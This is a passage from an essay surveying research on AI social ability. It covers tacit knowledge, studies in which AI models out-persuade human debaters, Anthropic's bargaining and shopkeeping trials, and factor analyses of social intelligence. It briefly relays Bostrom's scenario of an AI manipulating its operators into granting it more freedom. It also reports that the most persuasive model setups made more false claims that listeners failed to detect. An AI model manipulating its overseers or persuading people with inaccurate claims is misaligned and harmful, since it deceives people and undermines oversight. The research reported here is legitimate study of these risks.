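The British sociologist Harry Collins locates the missing knowledge in society. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes balancing on a bicycle from riding it in traffic. Balancing is hard to explain, but a machine can do it. Riding in traffic also requires knowing when drivers will give way and how assertive a cyclist can be. These conventions vary between cities and change over time. Collins argues that people learn them, and keep up with them, by living among others who follow them.

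Collins gave the body less importance than Dreyfus did because he thought people could learn a great deal through conversation alone. He had spent years talking to physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he tested himself by answering technical questions about their field. Nine physicists compared his answers with those of a specialist. Seven could not tell which were which, and two thought Collins was the specialist.

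### The reply that text records social knowledge

If conversation can teach so much, a language model might learn a great deal from text. Dreyfus's regress is a problem for programs that depend on explicit rules, but a language model learns from novels, advice columns, quarrels and apologies, in which people deal with particular cases. It can pick up patterns that no writer stated. In the 1970s, Dreyfus objected that programs that answered questions about restaurant stories could not say whether the waitress wore clothes or walked forwards. Today's chat assistants can easily answer these questions, even though stories rarely mention such things.

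Dreyfus anticipated part of this reply. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he accepted that neural networks do not need explicit rules, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a body something like theirs. A follower of Collins could add that text records a society at one moment, while its members keep correcting each other.

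Text is also an uneven record. People write more often about the neighbour who shouted at a queue-jumper than about the twenty who said nothing. Transcripts leave out tone, timing and glances. In FriendBench, people who read only what was said could not tell friends from strangers, although the researchers had chosen a topic that would reveal little.

### What each side should expect

If Dreyfus is right, models should do well when someone has already picked out what matters but badly when they have to identify it themselves, and training on more text should not remove the difference. Collins's view suggests that errors will be most common with conventions that are unspoken, recent or local. Those who think models can learn social norms from text should expect errors where little has been written, as with the populations that models simulate poorly because little text describes them. They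 should also expect these errors to become less common as developers add the missing text.

The NormReact results fit both Collins's view and the reply to it. The models identified the norms but overpredicted punishment. A person who had only read about social life, and never seen how often violations go unpunished, could make the same error. Training text that describes punishment more often than restraint would also produce it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on many accounts of ordinary restraint and testing it on unfamiliar kinds of violation. If the bias disappeared, the text was probably the cause.

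The video studies count against the strongest form of Dreyfus's claim. V-JEPA 2 has no human body or needs, but after a little training on people's judgements it came fairly close to the best possible score on new videos. Collins could accept this result more easily, since the judgements came from members of a society. The language models' success is weaker evidence that text is enough, because people with ordinary social knowledge had watched the videos and decided what to write down.

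SI-Bench gives Dreyfus more support. Some models could explain a situation better than the expert but could not respond to it as well, and the expert's replies got slightly worse after a formal analysis. The SHREC results also fit his view, since the models were much closer to people at choosing a correction than at noticing an error. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct replies scored only 0.46 points below the expert's, while the models' scores spanned almost 1.5 points. A difference that small, measured against one person, is weak evidence of a permanent barrier.

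A better test of Collins's view would use a convention that appeared after a model was trained. One copy of the model could read descriptions of the convention, while another talked with people who use it and correct the model's mistakes. If both copies had the same amount of text to learn from and only the second could handle new cases, it would have learned something from taking part that the descriptions left out.

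## Persuading people, bargaining with them and resisting their pressure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" an AI system could develop. The others are hacking, technology research, economic productivity, strategic planning and the ability to improve AI systems. He treats influencing people as a cognitive skill that depends on understanding their psychology and choosing words accordingly. He also argues that a system good enough at improving AI could raise its own intelligence and then acquire whichever of the other skills it lacked. If he is right on both points, a system with no particular skill at dealing with people could become better at it than anyone. It could then recruit supporters or talk its operators into giving it more freedom.

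The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) doubt this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will process information far better than people do, but argue that this advantage matters much more in some tasks than in others. For example, an adult's far greater intelligence is little help in getting a dog to give up a bone or a small child to give up a toy. They also argue that events involving many people soon become so unpredictable that even the best forecaster can't beat a rule of thumb, and that long, intricate plans therefore bring little benefit.

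Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information decided success in leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

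These points apply less well to a single conversation. An adult, unlike a toddler, can follow an argument, learn something new and change their mind. The Swedish tests did not measure persuasiveness, and they covered only the range of ability found among people. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to do best at short tasks with a measurable result, and they name marketing as a field where it will overtake people. Such tasks include a ten-minute sales pitch but not winning a political party's trust over several years.

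In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits everyone's performance in some tasks, including this one, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. The prediction is fairly narrow, since they count persuasive writing among the things AI does well, according to the magazine Prospect. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, and argue there and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as people and institutions put them to use.

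### AI models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with several groups of human persuaders. In three experiments, UK adults rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a program. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people towards the policy, relative to the control group.

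| Persuader | Number | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited at random | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 12.9 |

The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed them to rely on facts and evidence. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

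No individual seems to have been more persuasive than AI was on average. The best person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average in the same experiments. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

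The debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. In a direct comparison, their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

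Limiting the AI to about the debaters' length and speed was far more effective. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (−1.7 to 1.6). The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

In a fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to them gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.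 The canvassers also had to type, and they may be better at speaking to people.

Most of the effects faded. When the researchers recontacted people from the opinion experiments 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

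### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, compared possible sources of persuasiveness. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and post-training (any training added to the base model). The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect on people's opinions.

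| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training for GPT-4o, at about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade best, open models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade best, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
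| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) |

The benefit of scale was clear among models with the same post-training, but among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (−1.2 to 1.9 points). Instructions based on well-known theories of persuasion did worse than the instruction to use facts. Two of them, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

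Choosing the best reply is a one-step search that uses a model of how people respond. One model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. Another drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

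Models were generally more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Across different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions raised the estimated effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, but it also raised the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%.

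The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But listeners are unlikely to be much of a check on false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

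### Persuading without knowing the listener

A persuader who makes many relevant claims does not need to know which one will work. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of changing a listener's mind. The chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^*n*, or 85% for 37 claims, the average for unrestricted AI in 2026. A persuader who knows the listener better might give each claim a 20% chance but have time for only five, which gives a lower chance of success, 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

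The small benefit from information about the listener fits this explanation. That information included the listener's starting opinion and stated reasons for it, and in some conditions also their age, gender and politics. Even without it, every model could read and respond to what the listener wrote during the conversation. The experiments therefore show that details supplied in advance add little, but they don't show that a model would do equally well if it ignored the listener.

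Some results suggest the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Choosing the best reply added 2.3 points to the open models' effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so predicting listeners' reactions probably improved the replies in other ways too.

The coached debaters were also more persuasive per claim than the AI. Their 54% increase was about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies a total of around 4.6. The AI restricted to their speed made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen claims that suited their listener, or later claims in a conversation may matter less than the first few.

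An experiment could test how much a model's persuasiveness depends on understanding the listener and how much on arguing well about the subject. The model would write a set of arguments for each listener, and each person would then see either their own set or one written for somebody else with the same initial opinion. The sets would need to match in length, accuracy and number of claims. If people found their own set more convincing, the model must have used what it knew about them. If the two worked equally well, the model's skill would lie in arguing about the subject.

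### How far this settles the dispute

The results count against the idea that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in short written conversations. They also support Bostrom's view that AI can surpass people at influencing others. However, they don't support his reason, that a more intelligent system would understand people's psychology better. The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed, and a fast writer with a good memory for facts could have the same advantage without any special insight into people.

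Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still open because it concerns people acting against their own interests. People lose nothing by agreeing with a policy, and many are glad to give part of a small bonus to charity. A stronger test would ask people to do something they had good reason to refuse, although researchers could ethically run it only with small stakes.

The experiments also don't compare an AI system with people who have their own AI tools, which is the comparison that matters most to Barak and Edelman. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text. A debater allowed to send such text could presumably match the AI by forwarding its messages.

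Factors outside the system also still limit persuasion. The listeners were paid study participants who had set aside time to talk to a stranger. Outside a study, a persuader has to get people's attention first, and may be competing with a friend or doctor they already trust. The listeners also had little reason to be on their guard. In Diplomacy, where believing the wrong player can lose the game, Cicero persuaded people only about half as often as they persuaded each other.

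### Bargaining on someone's behalf

People who bargain have some interests in common and others that conflict. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $70, both gain from any price in between, but every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer. Each has to judge how much they can ask for without losing the deal.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI models bargained for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals without checking with anyone. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

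Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody in two of them. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

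The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the price or the chance of a sale.

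More capable models therefore bargained better in this market, but they bargained only with other versions of Claude. As with self-play programs in Hanabi, success among similar models may not carry over to people. A person might take offence at a low offer that another model would answer with a higher one. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to bargain over the same goods with Opus, Haiku or another person.

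The agents had very little information about the people they represented. One bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had predicted his taste correctly but failed to consider that he wouldn't want a second one.

### An AI shopkeeper that gave in to its customers

A good negotiator also has to resist pressure from the other side. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, while people refilled the shelves. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to make the model misbehave.

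Customers talked the AI system into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. When someone asked why it offered employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers, it agreed that this was an excellent point. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Other losses involved no pressure. The model priced metal cubes below cost because it did not research them first, and it kept charging $3 for a drink that employees could get free from the fridge next to it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

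Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which the shop did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The shopkeeper received a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers and a display of what it had paid for each item. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

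Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash's management.

Barak and Edelman imagined a contest between a firm with a human chief executive and one run entirely by AI, and expected the AI executive to have little advantage. Cash's poor record is only weak evidence for that view, because Cash used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and so had the same blind spots, and the trial included no shop with a human manager for comparison.

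Customers could still take advantage of the new shopkeeper. During a vote on a name for the boss, one employee claimed that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the shopkeeper believed this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected its actual chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

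Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try both the old and new versions in their newsroom, and they too found ways to get things for free. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), a brief AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the trials' losses at over $1,000.

### Why the shopkeeper gave in

Missing tools explain some of the losses. Without a record of what a cube cost, the model could easily sell it too cheaply, and Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. Poor memory may also explain why the model resumed the discounts after agreeing to stop them, but not why it granted so many in the first place.

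Anthropic suspects that the main cause was training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a kind friend would. Cash kept approving generous treatment even though its job was to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, which supports this explanation. The first shopkeeper did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. It could evidently resist pressure when it had been trained to refuse, but not when giving in looked like good service.

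The vote for chief executive looks more like a failure of social judgement. A human manager would probably have wondered whether the employee was joking, or asked to see the votes. But helpfulness could also explain this mistake, since an assistant usually does its job best by taking people at their word.

The improvement in the second phase doesn't show how much each of these causes mattered, because the models, tools, instructions and procedures all changed, and customers were growing tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic also did not train a less obliging model for comparison. All the models it used are now well behind the strongest ones.

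To find out why a model gives in to customers, researchers could show it the messages that had won discounts from it. Instead of replying, the model would say whether each customer was telling the truth and what they were trying to get. If it recognised the tricks, its difficulty would be in refusing people, and training on business results might fix that. If it still believed the customers, it would also need to get better at judging them.

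## Whether social ability is separate from general intelligence

Anthropic's AI shopkeeper could compare suppliers and check prices, yet it mistook a joke about a new chief executive for an election result. People sometimes call a colleague clever but bad with people, which implies that social ability is separate from general intelligence. Psychologists test such claims by giving many people a range of tests and checking which scores correlate, and researchers now do the same with AI models.

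### How to calculate a general factor

The general factor comes from the correlations in a table of test scores. In the simplest version, each person has one general ability, and each score combines that ability with something specific to the test. A test's loading, *λ*, measures how strongly it depends on the general ability. The correlation between any two tests *i* and *j* is then the product of their loadings:

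*r*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ᵢ × *λ*ⱼ

Suppose algebra and physics scores correlate at 0.72, algebra and vocabulary at 0.63, and physics and vocabulary at 0.56. The loading for algebra is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56), or 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for physics and 0.7 for vocabulary. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for algebra, 64% for physics and 49% for vocabulary, an average of 65%.

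The table might also include two social tests, one on recognising emotions and one on settling disputes, each with a loading of 0.5 on the general factor. They would correlate at 0.25 if they had only that factor in common. If they correlate at 0.60 instead, the general factor leaves 0.35 of the correlation unexplained, and the analysis needs a second factor that the social tests share. A table with only one social test could not reveal this second factor, because anything specific to that test would look the same as random error.

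### What a general factor cannot show

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear in test scores without any general ability. If each test draws at random on 600 of 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, any two tests will have about 360 in common. If every ability counts equally, their scores will correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. An analysis of these scores would produce a strong general factor.

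Abilities can also correlate because they have a common cause. Expensive cars tend to have better engines and brakes than cheap ones, but the brakes can still fail while the engine runs. Similarly, a developer with more money can buy more computing power and better data, which may improve a model's mathematics and its conversation in different ways.

Separate factors do not prove separate mechanisms. In a group of schoolchildren, French and German vocabulary might form two factors just because some children studied French and others German, even if they all learned their words in the same way.

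### Measuring social intelligence in people

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920) that people have three kinds of intelligence, for dealing with ideas, objects and other people. He described the third as the ability to understand and manage people and to act wisely in human relations. He expected it to be hard to measure because it appears more in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms than in a testing room.

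In the late 1920s, psychologists at George Washington University produced a written test of social intelligence that included judging social situations and remembering names and faces. Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the research on it in 1937. They concluded that the test depended so heavily on skill with words and ideas that it could hardly distinguish social intelligence from general intelligence. Written tests for language models can have the same weakness.

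Later psychologists had more success with emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014), MacCann, Joseph and colleagues gave 688 college students 15 conventional tests and six emotional ones. The emotional tests formed their own factor, which had a loading of 0.80 on general intelligence, so general intelligence accounted for about 64% of the variation in emotional intelligence. MacCann and colleagues concluded that emotional intelligence is a broad ability within general intelligence, like visual processing.

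The link is weaker for individual emotional skills. Olderbak, Semmler and Doebler (2019) combined many studies and found that intelligence correlated at about 0.4 with understanding emotions, but only about 0.2 with perceiving them, managing them or using them in thought. The figure of 0.80 is higher partly because it describes what the emotional skills have in common, with measurement error removed. None of these tests measures how well someone handles a real situation, such as calming down an angry neighbour.

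### Young children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding pointing and copying a solution.

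Children and chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68% of the physical tasks, and orangutans in about 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time, roughly twice as often as either ape species. A difference in general intelligence alone does not easily explain why the children did far better than chimpanzees on the social tasks but no better on the physical ones.

However, the experimenters were all human, and de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that only the apes had to deal with another species. The children had also spent their whole lives among people who point at things and expect to be copied. The gap could therefore reflect experience as well as an evolved ability.

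In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues analysed individual differences in the same data. The children's scores formed separate factors for spatial, physical and social tasks, while the chimpanzees' formed one spatial factor and one that combined physical and social tasks. Hopkins and colleagues later gave a version of the tests to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor, so the structure of ape intelligence is still disputed.

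### False beliefs and autism

If some people had difficulty only with social reasoning, that would be stronger evidence of a separate ability. In *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) reported such a case. They gave the Sally-Anne false-belief test to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing children aged about four.

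| Group | Passed | Average verbal mental age |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 4 of 20 | 5 years 5 months |
| Children with Down's syndrome | 12 of 14 | 2 years 11 months |
| Typically developing children | 23 of 27 | not tested (actual age 4 years 5 months) |

All the children could say where the marble was and where it had been at the start, so the autistic children had followed the story. They also had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, most of whom passed. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty understanding beliefs, independent of general intelligence.

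Later research weakened this conclusion. Happé (1995) found that autistic children's results on theory-of-mind tests depended strongly on their language skills. They had an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about nine, compared with about four for typically developing children. Language mattered for both groups but did not explain the whole gap. A meta-analysis by Yirmiya and colleagues (1998) found that people with intellectual disabilities also did worse on these tests than typically developing people, though the difference was larger for autistic people. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) argued that several classic findings had failed to replicate, and that different theory-of-mind tests correlate poorly with each other and with everyday social behaviour.

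Some apparent social difficulties may also depend on who is talking to whom. Crompton and colleagues (2020) had 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Autistic chains kept as many details as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with about 300 people, they found no reliable difference between the three kinds of chain. Neither study found that autistic people were worse at passing on information.

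### Partly separate brain networks

Brain scans show that the temporoparietal junction, an area near the back of each temple, becomes more active when people read about someone's false belief than when they read about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve something that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. Dufour and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in 462 adults and in 31 autistic adults, whose brain activity was very similar, so normal-looking brain activity does not guarantee easy social interaction.

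Many other kinds of difficult problems activate a different set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, which neuroscientists call the multiple-demand network. Woolgar and colleagues (2018) studied 80 people with brain damage and found that damage to this network predicted lower scores on reasoning tests. Roca and colleagues (2010) tested 44 people with frontal lobe damage. Their lower reasoning scores fully explained their difficulty with a card-sorting test and with listing words quickly, but not their difficulty with noticing social blunders or with dividing their time between several tasks, which is not a social skill.

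Social ability is only partly separate from general intelligence. Barbey, Colom and Grafman (2014) mapped brain injuries in 152 people and found that emotional and general intelligence depended on many of the same areas. Mitchell (2008) found that part of the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, also responds when people shift their attention in tasks with no social content.

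Even a clear separation in adults would not prove that people are born with a social faculty. Literate adults have a brain area that responds strongly to written words, although writing is too recent for the area to have evolved for that purpose. It takes on this role as people learn to read. Years of dealing with other people could shape part of the brain in a similar way.

### One factor in 156 models

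*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, a far larger sample than most studies of brain patients have. Only one factor was stronger than random data would produce, and it accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
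| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Customer service | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 0.768 |

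None of the ten benchmarks tests social skill. τ-Bench comes closest, because the model acts as a customer-service agent and talks to a simulated customer. But its score depends on whether the agent resolves the request correctly, not on whether a person would have enjoyed the conversation.

The general factor accounts for 67% of the variation in τ-Bench scores. The other 33% might include some social skill, but the table has only one such test, which isn't enough to separate that skill from random error or practice with customer-service software. The analysis shows that models good at science also tend to be good at programming, but it doesn't establish whether they are also good with people.

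The general factor may not extend to new kinds of test. In the same paper, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Psychologists regard it as one of the best single measures of general intelligence in people. The models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average on general benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but performance on this test appears to be only weakly related to the models' general factor. In an earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, so the number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include.

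### Eight models in five social games

To find out whether social skill has one dimension or several, researchers need to test the same models on many social tasks. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, used a system called COMPACT to have eight language models play 928 matches of five games, with two to five players in each match. In one game, a simplified Diplomacy with no board, players have lives and ammunition and try to be the last one standing. In another, players have different preferences among a set of options, but all do worst if they fail to agree on one. The other games involve dividing the gains of a coalition, sharing a limited resource, and naming the highest number that nobody else names.

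In every round, the models first exchanged private messages in pairs, then predicted what the others would do, and finally chose their own actions. Shoresh and colleagues gave each model a rating like those used in chess. The chance that model *i* does better than model *j* is:

*P* = 1 / [1 + 10^((*w*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ) / 400)]

GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small the lowest, 1420. The rating formula gives GPT-5 a 74% chance of outperforming Mistral Small, and Mistral Small outperformed GPT-5 about a quarter of the time.

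The researchers compared several ways of predicting which of two players would score more. They measured the predictions by the AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a method that always ranks the more likely winners higher.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rating for each model | 0.67 |
| One rating, adjusted for each game | 0.69 |
| One to seven hidden abilities for each model | 0.67–0.70 |
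| Behaviour in the match, weighted equally across games | 0.75 |
| Behaviour in the match, weighted separately for each game | 0.82 |

Several ratings per model predicted results only slightly better than one. The improvement should have been much larger if some models were good at forming alliances and others at sharing resources. However, separate abilities would be hard to detect with only eight models and five games.

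The single rating could just measure general capability. In both pairs of models from the same family, the larger model had the higher rating (1551 against 1435 for two Qwen3 models, and 1523 against 1488 for two open models from OpenAI). Shoresh and colleagues did not compare the ratings with scores on general benchmarks. They found that the differences between models shrank greatly when the players could not send messages, and took this as evidence that the games test more than analytical skill. But a model that is generally better at writing and following an argument would also lose much of its advantage without messages.

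### Influence, transparency and adaptability

The last two rows of the table use seven measures of how each player behaved in a match. Some came directly from the game. For example, theory of mind is how accurately a player predicted the others' actions, and transparency is how accurately the others predicted that player's actions. For influence, another model, GPT-5 mini, read the conversations and the players' private reasoning and rated how much each conversation had changed a player's decision. It also rated how far ahead players planned and how well they learned from earlier rounds (also called adaptability).

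Influence and transparency were the best predictors of success, followed by adaptability and assertiveness. Planning and theory of mind contributed least. Players who were easily influenced tended to do worse. Shoresh and colleagues suggest that talking, influencing events and adapting may work better than overthinking.

The rise in the AUC from 0.67 to 0.82 exaggerates how much the behaviour measures explain. They come from the same match whose result they predict, whereas a rating describes a model in general and is available before the match. A player with high influence in a match may also have had partners who already agreed with it.

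The low position of theory of mind is also hard to interpret because, in a two-player match, one player's accuracy at predicting the other is also the other player's transparency. The player who predicts better is therefore less transparent by the same margin. If the more transparent player tends to do better, two-player matches cannot show whether being predictable helps or predicting well hurts. The two measures can be separated only in games with more than two players.

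The ratings from GPT-5 mini are also uncertain, because a second model gave the same score, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 54% of cases. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human experts on a different task, judging role-played replies. Four models matched the experts' verdict in 43% to 45% of cases, compared with 84% for another person. The players in COMPACT were all language models, so its results cannot show what makes a model influential with people.

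### Whether understanding and acting come apart

SI-Bench suggested that social ability is not a single skill, since some models analysed conversations better than a human expert but wrote worse replies. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested both understanding people and choosing what to say to them, using the same 200 discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it.

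In the behavioural task, each model read a post and two replies and picked the reply that had changed the writer's mind. In the cognitive task, it read a post and one reply and predicted the writer's resulting belief, emotion and intention, choosing from four options for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| | Choosing the reply | Belief | Emotion | Intention |
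|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.0 | 60.0 | 25.8 | 64.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The largest Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were almost equally good at predicting the writer's state of mind, but their scores for choosing the persuasive reply differed by 14 percentage points. Gemma 27B predicted emotions no better than guessing, but chose the persuasive reply about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

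These are the most striking contrasts, but across all 15 sets of results, the behavioural score and the average cognitive score tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.60. Each behavioural score is based on only 200 pairs of replies, so it could easily be off by several points, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have scored 7 points below the older V3.2 by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for its gap with Qwen.

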